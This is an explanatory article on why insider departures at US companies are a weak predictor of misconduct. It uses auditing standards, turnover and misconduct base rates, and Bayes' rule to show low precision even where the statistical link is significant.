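# Base rates and false positives in using insider exits to forecast misconduct

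## How to test whether a departure predicts misconduct

Directors, executives and researchers often leave organisations, and outsiders sometimes read an exit as a sign that something is wrong inside. An exit or run of exits read this way is a *departure signal*. Most exits are *ordinary turnover*, which would happen whether or not anyone had broken a rule. People retire, fall ill, take better jobs, or lose out when a new chief executive arrives. A departure signal is informative only to the extent that exits are more common where there is misconduct than where there is none. Forecasting with it also requires knowing how common misconduct is overall.

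### The auditors' red flag

US auditors already use a version of this signal. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for audits of US public companies, lists many example risk factors in an appendix to *AS 2401*, its standard on fraud. One is "High turnover of senior management, counsel, or board members." Another covers high turnover among accounting, internal audit and IT staff.

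The wording is old and still in force. AS 2401 carries a 2002 copyright notice from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and the PCAOB took over a batch of AICPA standards on an interim basis in April 2003. The PCAOB's archived list for fiscal years beginning before 15 December 2014 has an identical turnover entry. The Board has since rewritten neighbouring entries on related-party transactions, but not this one. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists amendments to AS 2401, so the wording may change. But in November 2026 staff were still evaluating feedback and drawing up a project plan, and the Board had issued no proposal.

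The AICPA, which still writes the standards for private-company audits, also kept the factor when it drafted a replacement for its fraud standard. The draft for public comment, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), lists high turnover of senior management, legal counsel "or those charged with governance". The AICPA's standards board approved the final standard in August 2026. It takes effect for audits of periods ending on or after 15 December 2028, according to the AICPA's *New Auditing Standard Clarifies and Enhances CPAs' Responsibilities Relating to Fraud* (2026), though firms may adopt it earlier.

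The PCAOB warns in *AS 2110*, the companion standard on assessing risk, that its risk factors "do not necessarily indicate the existence of fraud", though they are often present where fraud exists. AS 2401 has a similar warning about suspicious conditions in general. A missing contract may have been lost, and an employee who alleges fraud may be mistaken or have other motives. The Board also cautions that the order of its list does not reflect how often the factors occur. It gives no frequencies and no threshold for "high" turnover.

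The PCAOB groups its fraud risk factors by three conditions that are generally present when fraud occurs: an incentive or pressure, an opportunity, and an attitude that lets people justify the act. It lists high turnover under opportunity, as a sign of a complex or unstable organisation, alongside difficulty in working out who controls the company. This placement implies that exits weaken oversight and make fraud easier. Outsiders usually assume the reverse, that fraud is already under way and someone leaves because they saw it or fear the consequences. Either mechanism would produce a correlation between exits and fraud, but the timing would differ. If exits only create opportunities, a resignation in 2020 is poor evidence of a fraud in 2018.

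An auditor who notices high turnover must decide whether it amounts to a fraud risk. Under AS 2110, she may decide that it does even when only one of the three conditions is present. Every fraud risk counts as a significant risk, so she must then evaluate the controls meant to address it and design a response, perhaps a surprise site visit or a stock count on an unexpected date. The PCAOB states that risk assessment alone is not enough evidence for an audit opinion. For the auditor, a false alarm means some extra hours of work, so a flag can be worth using even if most of the companies that trigger it are honest. A false alarm does more harm to an investor who sells on the news of a resignation, and more still to the people at an honest company whom a commentator accuses.

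### Exits among frauds, and frauds among exits

The PCAOB observes that risk factors are often present where fraud exists. This describes the share of known frauds that had a risk factor. Someone who has just read about a resignation needs to know the share of all resignations that came with fraud. The two proportions can be very different, and people easily confuse them.

*84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026), published by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, reports that 84% of perpetrators had shown some warning sign, such as financial trouble or living beyond their means. The study covers 2,402 cases of workplace fraud that certified examiners investigated across 143 countries. It includes no honest employees for comparison, and plenty of honest employees have money trouble. If 84% of honest employees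 also showed a flag, the flag would not help predict fraud. If only 8.4% did, a flag would be ten times as common among fraudsters. The ACFE's figure is consistent with either rate.

A list of scandals that followed a finance director's exit, however long, includes no clean companies. To test whether exits predict misconduct, a researcher also has to count exits at clean companies.

### An invented example

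In a hypothetical set of 1,000 firms, 10 are crooked. Over some period, senior people leave 60% of the crooked firms and 30% of the clean ones. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy; real exit and misconduct rates have to come from data. The firms fall into four groups, depending on whether they are crooked and whether senior people left.

| | Exit | No exit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
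| Crooked firms | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Clean firms | 297 | 693 | 990 |
| All firms | 303 | 697 | 1,000 |

The figures below all come from this table. The *base rate* is how often misconduct occurs in the whole population, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. *Recall* is the share of misconduct cases that the signal flags, here 6 of 10, or 60%. The *false positive rate* is the share of clean cases that it flags, here 297 of 990, or 30%. Each of those 297 firms is a *false positive*. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that involve misconduct, here 6 of 303, or just under 2%.

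The ACFE's 84% is a recall figure, the share of misconduct cases that showed the warning sign. A reader of a resignation announcement wants precision, the share of firms with exits that have misconduct. Because clean firms outnumber crooked ones by 99 to 1, most firms with exits are clean ones with ordinary turnover.

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more often the signal appears in firms with misconduct than in firms without it. It equals recall divided by the false positive rate, which here is 60% / 30% = 2. A firm that loses a senior insider is therefore about twice as likely to have misconduct as a firm picked at random, but there is still a 98% chance that it has none.

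Treating each exit as proof of misconduct would produce 301 mistakes, with 297 firms wrongly accused and 4 frauds missed, while calling every firm clean would produce 10. The comparison is a little unfair, since missing a fraud may do more harm than suspecting an honest firm, but it gives a sense of how far an exit is from proving misconduct.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The general rule behind the example is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

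odds after the signal = odds before × likelihood ratio

Before the signal, the odds of misconduct are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. Multiplying by 2 gives odds of 2 to 99. The probability is the favourable part divided by the total, 2 / (2 + 99) = 1.98%, which matches the table.

The derivation takes two lines. Write M for misconduct, C for a clean firm and D for a departure, and read P(M | D) as the probability of misconduct given a departure. Bayes' rule in its ordinary form is P(M | D) = P(D | M) × P(M) / P(D), and likewise for C. Divide one by the other, and P(D), the overall frequency of departures, cancels:

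P(M | D) / P(C | D) = [P(M) / P(C)] × [P(D | M) / P(D | C)]

The left side is the odds after the signal. On the right are the odds before and the likelihood ratio.

For an exit to make misconduct as likely as not, the likelihood ratio in the example would have to be 99. Higher recall alone can't achieve this, because even if insiders left every crooked firm, the ratio would rise only to 3.3 and the precision to 3.3% (10 of the 307 firms with exits). The false positive rate has to fall until, with recall still at 60%, exits occur at no more than 6 of the 990 clean firms. This is the reason to try to isolate *surprise departures*, exits that a statistical model of age, tenure, other commitments and company performance did not expect. Excluding predictable retirements lowers the false positive rate, and it helps as long as it doesn't also exclude too many of the exits that are linked to misconduct.

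The base rate matters just as much. Suppose an investigator has other grounds for suspecting a particular firm and puts the chance of misconduct there at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The same exit, with its likelihood ratio of 2, raises the odds to 2 to 4, a probability of 33%. A signal that is nearly useless for screening the whole market can therefore be useful once there is independent evidence about one company. Two people who agree on a resignation's likelihood ratio can still reach very different conclusions if they start from different base rates.

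The absence of a departure is weak evidence against misconduct. Of the 697 firms without one, 4 engaged in misconduct, so the probability falls from 1% to about 0.6%.

Several exits at one firm are rarely independent evidence of misconduct. If they were, and each had a likelihood ratio of 2, the ratios would multiply: two exits would give a ratio of 4, three would give 8, and it would take seven to bring the odds in the example past even. But when five vice-presidents leave in the months after a merger, the merger explains all five exits, and multiplying their ratios would grossly overstate the evidence. The cluster should instead be treated as a single signal, with a new count of how often such clusters occur at firms with misconduct and at firms without it.

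The length of the observation period also matters and is easy to get wrong. If 10% of clean firms lose a senior insider in any given year, independently from one year to the next (again invented numbers), about 41% will lose at least one over five years. A commentator who finds a resignation in the five years before a scandal has therefore found something that about four in ten clean firms would also show. The false positive rate and the base rate must both cover the same period as the claim being tested.

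### Why a significant link can go with low precision

Studies of exits and misconduct usually report whether the link is statistically significant, meaning whether the gap between two rates, such as 60% and 30%, is bigger than chance would plausibly produce. The answer depends heavily on how much data there is. In the 1,000-firm example, the gap is about two standard errors wide (a standard error measures how far such an estimate typically strays by luck), right at the conventional edge of significance, because only 10 firms are crooked. With 100,000 firms, of which 1,000 are crooked, the same gap is about twenty standard errors wide, far too large to attribute to chance. The precision is still just under 2%, because only 600 of the 30,300 firms with an exit are crooked.

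More data makes a researcher surer that the likelihood ratio is above 1, but it doesn't raise the ratio or make misconduct more common. Precision, the share of exits that are linked to misconduct, depends only on the likelihood ratio and the base rate of misconduct. A researcher can therefore be almost certain that exits predict misconduct even when nearly all exits are innocent.

The *odds ratio*, which many regression studies report, can also make a signal look more precise than it is. It compares the odds of misconduct at firms with an exit (6 to 297) with the odds at firms without one (4 to 693). Here it is 3.5, while the likelihood ratio is only 2. A reader who multiplies the base odds by 3.5 would put precision at 3.4%, well above the true figure of about 2%. The odds ratio is a legitimate measure, but it is relative to firms without exits, whereas the base rate covers all firms.

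The other habit is using a *matched sample*, which has about as many fraud firms as clean firms, chosen to be alike in size and industry. Fraud is rare, and matching lets researchers compare similar firms without collecting data on thousands of clean ones. In a sample of 10 fraud firms and 10 clean firms with the same exit rates as before, exits occur at 6 of the fraud firms and 3 of the clean firms, so two-thirds of the flagged firms are frauds. The likelihood ratio is still 2, but the researcher has set the base rate at 50% by choosing the sample, so the 67% precision applies only if half of all firms are frauds.

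A matched study can therefore supply a likelihood ratio but not the base rate, which a forecaster has to estimate from the whole population of firms. Even there, researchers can generally count only *detected misconduct*, the cases that came to light through enforcement, restatement, lawsuit or admission, so some firms counted as clean may have committed undetected misconduct.

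## How often insiders leave and how often misconduct comes to light

In the invented example, senior people left 30% of clean firms and misconduct occurred at 1% of all firms. In counts from large US companies, the first figure is near 37% for independent directors alone. The second ranges from roughly 0.5% to nearly 4% a year, depending on how researchers define misconduct.

### Directors

An independent director sits on a company's board without working for the company or having business ties to it. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, followed 16,497 independent directors at 2,282 US firms from 1999 to 2010. They compared each firm's consecutive proxy statements, which shareholders receive before the annual meeting, and counted a director as gone if their name was missing from the later one. In any one year, 7.5% of the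 directors left, but at least one left in 36.8% of *firm-years* (one firm in one year).

Those two figures differ because each firm has several independent directors, between six and seven in this sample. If each director left independently with a probability of 7.5%, about 40% of firm-years would see an exit. The real figure is a little lower, partly because exits cluster, with 7,154 departures falling in 5,308 firm-years. Fahlenbrach and colleagues also dropped any firm-year in which more than five directors left, since a takeover was the likely cause, so their sample can't be used to estimate how common mass walkouts are.

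Most of these exits are routine. The typical departing director was over 69, and many boards make directors retire at 70 or 72. To exclude such cases, Fahlenbrach and colleagues built three measures of a surprise departure. The crudest counts every exit before the age of 70, and 56.4% of departures qualify. The other two use a statistical model of who leaves, and count an exit as a surprise if the director's estimated chance of staying another year was above 75%. About 30% of departures qualify under each. Fahlenbrach and colleagues acknowledge that the 75% threshold is arbitrary. At 80%, the share of surprises drops to 24%, and at 50% it rises to 52%.

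Even under the strictest measure, which accounts for the firm's performance as well as the director's circumstances, about 13% of firm-years had at least one surprise exit, or roughly one large company in eight in a given year. Under the age rule, the figure was 23%.

### Chief executives and finance chiefs

A company normally has one chief executive, so the turnover rate per person is also the rate per firm. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, counted 3,521 changes of chief executive in 31,652 years of tenure between 1993 and 2011, or 11.1% a year. They studied companies that had at some point belonged to the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US listed firms. The rate seems fairly stable over time. The executive recruiter Spencer Stuart, in *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026), counted 168 new chief executives in 2025, the most since 2010 and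 again about 11% of 1,500.

For the years to 2010, Jenter and Lewellen sorted these exits into those forced by the board and those that were voluntary, using a standard procedure based on press reports, the executive's age, and the gap between the announcement and the exit. They counted 879 forced and 2,395 voluntary exits, or 3.2% and 8.6% of chief executives a year. Forced exits made up 27% of those sorted, compared with typically 13% to 21% in earlier studies.

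Companies don't have to disclose why a chief executive left, and both sides usually prefer a departure to look voluntary. Jenter and Lewellen found that the rate of exits classed as voluntary rose as performance worsened, from 6.8% a year among the best-performing 5% of firms to 13.7% among the worst 5%. Many of these executives presumably sensed that they were no longer wanted. Jenter and Lewellen estimate that 38% to 55% of all chief executive exits would not have happened if the firm had been doing well.

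Gentry, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018*, took a slower route and had coders read the news coverage and regulatory filings for each exit. They sorted 4,141 departures by reason:

| Reason | Departures | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement | 2,193 | 53% |
| Dismissal for job performance | 870 | 21% |
| Dismissal for personal issues | 153 | 4% |
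| New opportunity | 117 | 3% |
| Illness or death | 117 | 3% |
| Other (mergers, interim appointments and similar) | 649 | 16% |
| No documentation found | 42 | 1% |

The 153 dismissals for personal issues, about eight a year across the whole index, come closest to what an outsider suspects when an executive leaves abruptly. They cover breaches of company policy, cheating on expenses and similar behaviour. Not all of them involve misconduct by the organisation, which is what a departure signal is meant to detect, because a chief executive who cheats on expenses may work for a company with clean accounts.

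Even careful coders classify some exits differently. When Gentry and colleagues compared their dataset with three others used in published research, the four differed on whether an exit was a dismissal between 10% and 25% of the time. One dataset recorded the exit of iGate's chief executive as routine succession, although the company had terminated him over sexual harassment charges. Total exit counts also vary by source. Gentry and colleagues found more than 200 exits in every year from 2010 to 2017, well above Spencer Stuart's supposed record of 168 in 2025, partly because they included mergers, interim chiefs and companies that had dropped out of the index.

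Finance chiefs matter most to people watching for fraud because they are responsible for the accounts, and they leave more often than chief executives. Among companies in the Fortune 500 or S&P 500, 120 of 664 (18.1%) changed their finance chief in 2025, up from 102 of 667 the year before, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Looking to land a CFO role?*. Fortune (2026) reports a projected 18.3% for 2026 and a ten-year average of 16%. All of these figures come from one search firm, Crist Kolder Associates. *Great Expectations*, by another recruiter, Russell Reynolds, reports that turnover across the world's leading stock indices averaged 14.8% a year for finance chiefs and 11% for chief executives over six years.

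The reasons finance chiefs leave are less well documented than those for chief executives. Zhang, Mount and Zhang (2025), in *A database of chief financial officer turnover and dismissal*, point out that existing databases rarely record them, and have built an open one for the S&P 1500. The nearest thing to a current breakdown is a Russell Reynolds figure in CFO Brew's *CFO turnover increases but so do promotions to CEO* (2026), which shows that 60% of the finance chiefs who left in 2025 were retiring. If that share held for the companies in the Crist Kolder count, about 7% of them lost a finance chief for some other reason that year. That 7% includes promotions and moves to better jobs, so the share whose finance chief was pushed out is smaller.

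Executive exits also cluster. Talukdar, Mollah and colleagues (2025), in *Does a CEO turnover lead to a CFO turnover?*, studied US listed companies from 2005 to 2019 and found that a change of chief executive significantly raised the chance of a change of finance chief the following year. They quote a Spencer Stuart consultant who puts the chance of a new finance chief within two years of a new chief executive at more than 50%. At the ordinary rate of 16% a year, the two-year chance would be 29%. A new chief executive who wants to choose their own finance chief is enough to produce two exits close together, which can look suspicious in a timeline.

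The chance of a false positive rises if the loss of *any* senior insider counts as a signal. At annual rates of 36.8% for independent directors, 11.1% for chief executives and 16% for finance chiefs, 53% of companies would lose at least one such person in a year if the three kinds of exit were statistically independent. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because the exits cluster and the three rates come from different sets of firms. Even so, a company where nothing is wrong has roughly even odds of losing someone senior within a year.

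### What counts as misconduct

The narrowest common definition of misconduct counts only cases in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, has acted. Since 1982 the SEC has published Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Releases, which it issues during or at the end of an investigation into a company, an officer or an auditor. *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements* (Dechow, Ge and colleagues, 2011) covers 2,190 releases issued up to June 2005. They named 896 firms, since one scandal can lead to many releases (Enron had 24). Of those firms, 676 had misstated their accounts for identifiable periods. The rest had paid bribes, broken disclosure rules, or misstated figures for periods that the researchers could not identify.

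Dechow and colleagues matched 837 misstated company-years to firms with a standard securities identifier. The count averaged 42 a year from 1987 to 2001 and peaked at 66 in 1999. If we assume 7,000 listed US companies, the yearly rate was roughly 0.6% on average and 0.9% at its peak.

Nearly every firm in this group belongs there, because the SEC has a limited budget and pursues cases with strong evidence. Dechow and colleagues note that it acts only once it has established intent or gross negligence. Many manipulators therefore go unidentified, and how many is a separate problem that applies to every definition here. The SEC also finds its cases through press reports, tips and companies' own corrections, and it reviews only about a third of public companies' financial statements each year. Large firms attract more of this attention. The top tenth by market value supplied 14.7% of the misstating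 firms and the bottom tenth 5.1%, though Dechow and colleagues had to drop some small firms that lacked identifiers.

A company may also have to *restate* its accounts, which means publishing corrected versions of ones it has already issued. Most restatements are not evidence of fraud. A US government database, which included restatements regardless of intent, listed about 2,309 for January 1997 to September 2005. That is some 264 a year, roughly nine times the yearly number of firms in the SEC group. Many resulted from a misreading of the accounting rules. Fahlenbrach and colleagues therefore kept only restatements for *irregularities*, meaning that other researchers had classed the error as intentional, a regulator was involved, or the data provider had labelled it fraud. Such an announcement followed within 12 months for 183 of 11,660 firm-years (1.57%). This count excludes fraud that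 the company never corrects in public and wrongdoing that leaves the accounts accurate.

The broadest of the three is the securities class action, a lawsuit on behalf of a company's shareholders that alleges they were misled. In the same study, 3.78% of firm-years were followed by one within 12 months. Lawyers can file without waiting for a regulator, so these suits may include cases that the SEC never takes on. They also include many companies with no proven misconduct, because a complaint is only an allegation. Dechow and colleagues describe suits alleging misstatement as very common after a sharp fall in the share price, even without clear evidence.

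Chief executives are more likely to leave after poor share performance, and shareholders are more likely to sue after a price collapse. One bad year can therefore lead to both a resignation and a class action at an honest company. A researcher who uses exits to predict misconduct, and treats lawsuits as evidence of it, will count that resignation as a correct prediction.

The three definitions overlap, so their rates can't be added together. The SEC often makes a company restate its accounts as part of a settlement, and a restatement often prompts an SEC investigation. All three mainly cover what listed companies tell investors, so they leave out most safety violations, environmental damage and abuse of staff, and seldom include privately held companies.

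### One signal, four base rates

The table assumes that an exit doubles the odds of trouble (a likelihood ratio of 2) under each definition, as in the invented example. This is generous, since the rise that Fahlenbrach and colleagues measured after surprise exits was closer to a quarter. The last row uses their broader category of "bad events", which adds extreme monthly share price falls and badly received acquisitions to restatements and lawsuits.

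| What the forecaster is predicting | Base rate per year | Probability after an exit | Likelihood ratio needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC accounting case (rough) | 0.6% | 1.2% | 166 |
| Restatement for irregularities | 1.57% | 3.1% | 63 |
| Securities class action | 3.78% | 7.3% | 25 |
| Any bad event | 18.8% | 31.7% | 4.3 |

The forecast rises from about one in eighty to nearly one in three even though the strength of the signal stays the same. In practice the likelihood ratio would also vary from row to row, since insiders may foresee some kinds of trouble better than others. Anyone who reports that a third of exits precede "trouble" should define the term. In the bottom row it mostly means share price falls, which alone affect 13.8% of firm-years and are not misconduct.

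### Dates and windows

The base rate of misconduct depends on whether researchers date it by when it happened or when it came to light. The US government's restatement database lists Xerox under 2002, though the restated accounts were for 1997 to 2001. A study that looks for announcements in the 12 months after an exit would count a 1998 departure from Xerox as ordinary turnover, even though it happened during the misstatement.

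The SEC data show how long misconduct can take to come to light. The agency issued 237 releases in 2003, the most of any year in the series, but Dechow and colleagues attributed only 3 misstated company-years to 2003, against 60 to 2000. Companies probably had not reformed that quickly. The collection stopped in June 2005, before the SEC had dealt with most misstatements from the last few years. Any recent year will look cleaner than it was for the same reason, so a recent resignation is hard to classify as a correct signal or a false positive.

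A longer window includes more of the late discoveries, but also more exits. If each year were independent, about 7.6% of firms would announce a restatement for irregularities within five years, up from 1.57% in one, and about 90% would lose at least one independent director. Both five-year figures are probably a bit high, because some firms are repeat offenders and some boards are unusually stable. Even so, if 90% of clean firms show a signal, its likelihood ratio is at most about 1.1, because recall cannot exceed 100%.

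### The ceiling on precision

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on precision before anyone measures how exits and misconduct are linked. By Bayes' rule, precision is recall times the base rate, divided by the overall rate of exits. Since recall is at most 1,

precision ≤ base rate of misconduct / rate of exits

Reaching this limit would require an exit at *every* firm that went on to have trouble. The table works it out for one-year windows.

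| Exit during the year | Share of firms | Ceiling for restatements | Ceiling for class actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any independent director | 36.8% | 4% | 10% |
| Finance chief | 16% | 10% | 24% |
| Independent director, surprise exit | 13.1% | 12% | 29% |
| Chief executive | 11.1% | 14% | 34% |
| Chief executive, forced out | 3.2% | 49% | none |

Class actions are more common than forced exits, so the formula sets no limit in the last cell. The rates come from different samples and periods, and the misconduct rates date from 1999 to 2010, which included the Enron and WorldCom scandals. The table is therefore best treated as a guide to orders of magnitude, and a forecaster today would want newer rates.

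Real precision will be well below these limits. If 60% rather than all of the firms heading for a restatement had lost an independent director, the 4% in the first row would fall to 2.6%. Rarer exits have higher limits, but forced exits of chief executives could flag every restating firm only if half of all such dismissals happened at those firms.

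## How much an insider's exit raises the odds of trouble

The ceilings in the last table assume that every firm heading for trouble loses an insider first, but many do not. In the largest US study cited here, firms that lost an independent director were not detectably more likely to run into trouble over the following year. Firms that lost one unexpectedly were slightly more likely to, with a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.2 to 1.4 for a later restatement. Researchers who start from known frauds and look back at who left get ratios nearer 1.6. All of these ratios are below the 2 assumed in the invented example.

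### Isolating the surprises

Fahlenbrach and colleagues, whose counts of director turnover appear in the previous section, ran the large study. For 14,428 firm-years at US companies, they tracked the 12 months after each annual proxy statement and compared firms that had lost an independent director with firms that had not.

One of the three measures of a surprise departure is a simple age cutoff. The other two use a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method for estimating how much each characteristic multiplies a director's chance of leaving in a given year. Age had the largest effect, with directors over 69 being 3.2 times as likely to leave as comparable younger ones. Missing more than a quarter of board meetings in the previous year multiplied the chance by 2.2, a recent change of chief executive by 1.26, and a new seat on another company's board by 1.21. Audit committee members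 were about 12% less likely to leave.

The model uses these multipliers to estimate each director's chance of staying another year, and the 75% threshold applies to that estimate. The second measure uses only facts about the director. The third adds facts about the firm, including its profits and share price, so that a director whom the board pushes out after bad results counts as an expected exit. The second and third measures flag nearly the same people (their correlation is 0.91). The results below use the third unless stated otherwise. The findings were similar when Fahlenbrach and colleagues moved the threshold to 50% or 80%.

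The reasons companies give for directors' departures are a poor guide. Until August 2004 a company had to disclose why a director left only if there was a disagreement and the director asked for disclosure. Among roughly 160 surprise departures that companies announced after that date, only two directors cited a disagreement with management. Most gave no reason or a personal one, such as too many commitments.

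The surprises will include directors who saw something alarming, but also those who fell ill, moved abroad, took a government job or got bored.

### What followed

| Outcome within 12 months | Share of all firm-years | Rise after any independent director's exit | Rise after a surprise exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement for irregularities | 1.57% | 0.1 points | 0.4 points |
| Securities class action | 3.78% | 0.4 points | 0.9 points |
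| Extreme monthly share price fall | 13.8% | 0.1 points | 1.3 points |
| Any bad event | 18.8% | 0.9 points | 3.1 points |

All the rises in the fourth column are statistically significant, though those of 0.4 and 0.9 points are significant only at the loose 10% level. None of the rises in the third column is significant. The regressions control for things like sales, board size and recent performance, so these are differences between otherwise similar firms. After a surprise exit, the share price reaction to a firm's takeover bids was also 1.7 percentage points worse.

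The null result for departures in general does not rule out a link. Every estimate in the third column is positive, and the one for restatements is imprecise, with a 95% range for the odds ratio of about 0.9 to 1.6. But any link would have to be small for a sample with 183 restatements to miss it, and Fahlenbrach and colleagues found no extra trouble when they looked separately at firms whose departures were all expected.

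With the age-based measure, the rise in bad events was 1.6 points, about half the rise with the two model-based measures, as one would expect if a cruder measure includes more ordinary turnover.

Over the year after a surprise exit, the shares of affected firms also trailed those of firms with no departures by about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a month, after adjustment for standard risk factors. Return on assets fell by about 0.7 percentage points more than at matched firms. Investors seem to have noticed some of this at the time, since share prices fell by 0.4% to 0.7% around the announcement of a surprise exit and didn't fall after an expected one. In China, Ding Yuan and Zhang Hua found that performance often declined after an independent director resigned in mid-term or after a single term. The decline was steeper at firms already in financial distress, according to *Jumping off the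 Sinking Ship*, a summary from CEIBS, the business school where both work. Poor performance isn't misconduct, though, and a director who leaves before a bad year may have noticed only that sales were weak.

All the US figures come from the December 2015 working paper. Fahlenbrach and colleagues published the article in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2017. Its abstract lists the same adverse outcomes but gives no magnitudes, so the final tables may differ in detail.

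### From a 25.5% increase to counts

Fahlenbrach and colleagues describe the restatement result as a 25.5% increase in probability, which is 0.4 divided by 1.57. Giving the result as counts makes it harder for a hurried reader to conclude that a quarter of surprise exits precede a restatement, or that an exit adds 25 percentage points to the risk.

Surprise exits occurred in 13.1% of firm-years, or 131 in every 1,000. Call the restatement rate among the other 869 firm-years *p*. The rate after a surprise exit is then *p* + 0.4 points, and the two must average out to 1.57%:

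0.131 × (*p* + 0.4) + 0.869 × *p* = 1.57

This gives *p* = 1.52%, and 1.92% after a surprise exit. Per 1,000 firm-years:

| | Restatement within 12 months | No restatement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise exit | 2.5 | 128.5 | 131 |
| No surprise exit | 13.2 | 855.8 | 869 |
| All firm-years | 15.7 | 984.3 | 1,000 |

Of the 131 flagged firm-years, 2.5 were followed by a restatement, a precision of 1.9%. Recall is 16% and the false positive rate is 13.1%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If exits and restatements were unrelated, 2.1 of the flagged firm-years would still have been followed by a restatement, so the signal adds roughly half a case per 1,000 firm-years. An investigator would have to examine nearly 300 firms after surprise exits to find one more restatement than she would by picking the same number of firms at random.

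The same steps work for the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Cases expected by chance among 131 flagged | Cases implied by the study | Precision | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement for irregularities | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.9% | 1.2 |
| Securities class action | 5.0 | 6.0 | 4.6% | 1.2 |
| Extreme monthly share price fall | 18.1 | 19.6 | 14.9% | 1.1 |
| Any bad event | 24.6 | 28.2 | 21.5% | 1.2 |

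The conversion assumes that the 13.1% share, which comes from the whole sample, also holds in the smaller sets of firm-years behind each outcome. It also assumes that the difference between otherwise similar firms equals the raw difference between firms with and without surprise exits. The published figures are rounded, so a 0.4 could be anything from 0.35 to 0.45.

A fourth assumption, which matters more, is that dividing the 0.4-point increase by the average risk of 1.57% gives the relative increase. The 0.4 points is a *marginal effect*, the change in probability that a logistic regression implies for some typical firm. The regression's coefficient of 0.419 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.52, which for rare events means an increase of about half, double the published 25.5%. The marginal effect and the odds ratio can both be right, because an odds ratio of 1.52 adds 0.4 points for a firm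 whose starting risk is a little under 1%. The typical firm in the regression probably has a risk that low, since a minority of much riskier firms pulls the average up. Dividing by the average then understates the relative increase.

The odds ratio instead implies that about 2.9 of the 131 flagged firm-years precede a restatement, which gives a precision of 2.2% and a likelihood ratio of 1.4. Both methods give a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for lawsuits, so they differ only for restatements, the rarest outcome. The 95% range around the coefficient gives likelihood ratios from just over 1.0 to about 1.9, which is wider than the gap between the methods. Even at the top of that range, only 3% of surprise exits would precede a restatement.

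About 1,530 of the 11,660 firm-years in the actual sample had a surprise exit, and 24 of those would have preceded a restatement by chance. The study's results imply that between 29 and 34 did. The best available evidence that surprise exits predict irregularities therefore consists of five to ten extra cases over 12 years.

Counting only surprise exits helps, as expected for an event as rare as a restatement. Flagging every independent director's exit marks 368 of every 1,000 firm-years, of which about 6 precede a restatement, and gives a likelihood ratio between 1.0 and 1.1. Flagging only surprise exits cuts false alarms by nearly two-thirds, but it also misses more than half of the restatements the broader flag would have caught, so the ratio improves only a little.

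An investigator who already puts the chance of misconduct at 20% on other grounds should raise it to between 23% and 26% when she learns of a surprise exit. With the invented likelihood ratio of 2, she would have raised it to 33%.

### Does the exit cause the trouble?

Directors might leave unexpectedly because they see trouble coming, or their exit might cause the trouble, since turnover weakens oversight in the PCAOB's view.

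Independent directors have a motive to leave early. An early draft of the study, which covered 10,513 firms from 1989 to 2004, compared them with executives who sit on their own company's board. Business Ethics' *The Dark Side of Independent Board Members* (2010) reports its argument that an executive who quits the board usually has to quit the job too, and so has a reason to stay and repair the firm. An outsider who stays risks only a damaged reputation when the bad news breaks, and can avoid it by leaving. Money is a lesser worry, since outside directors very rarely pay out of their own pockets when shareholders sue. In a 2009 survey that Fahlenbrach and colleagues cite, 26% of directors who had resigned or planned to do so gave personal liability and reputation as a reason.

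Fahlenbrach and colleagues used directors' deaths to test whether directors leave because they foresee trouble or whether their departures cause it. A death removes a director from the board, but not because she foresaw trouble. If losing a director causes trouble, trouble should also follow deaths. The sample contains 124 deaths of independent directors.

Fahlenbrach and colleagues used a two-stage regression. The first stage estimates that a director's death raises the chance that a firm-year counts as having a surprise exit by only 19 percentage points, presumably because many directors who die are old enough that the model already expected them to leave. The second stage estimates that each surprise exit caused by a death raises the rate of bad events by 17 percentage points, with a standard error of 17, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. From this they conclude that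 directors mostly leave in anticipation of trouble, and they kept that conclusion in the published article.

The test is too weak to support it. The 95% range runs from a fall of 16 points to a rise of 50, which includes both zero and the 3.1 points that the ordinary regression found. As a rough calculation, suppose exits cause the whole 3.1-point rise. A death would then raise the chance of a bad event by 19% of 3.1 points, or 0.6 points. Across 124 deaths, that is less than one extra bad event on top of about 23 that would have happened anyway. Luck alone typically shifts that 23 by about four in either direction, so the data could not have shown the effect even if it were real.

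Fahlenbrach and colleagues anticipate this complaint and point out that other researchers have found strong effects with a similar number of deaths. But the example they give measured share price reactions, which every firm has, whereas most firms have no bad event to count. They also report that the separate estimates for restatements and lawsuits were small and negative, the opposite of what we would expect under the causal account. This is a fair point, although estimates this noisy can easily be negative even when the true effect is positive. For extreme share price falls, the estimate was positive and significant at the 10% level, and there they accept that the exit itself may be a cause. When they used only sudden deaths, the estimate for bad events was 3.6 points, which is also indistinguishable from zero but almost exactly what we would expect under the causal account.

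The direction of causation hardly matters to a forecaster, because the likelihood ratio is the same either way, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to infer from a resignation that the director knew something. If vacancies cause some of the trouble, then some directors left before there was any trouble to know about.

### Directors who leave while the fraud is under way

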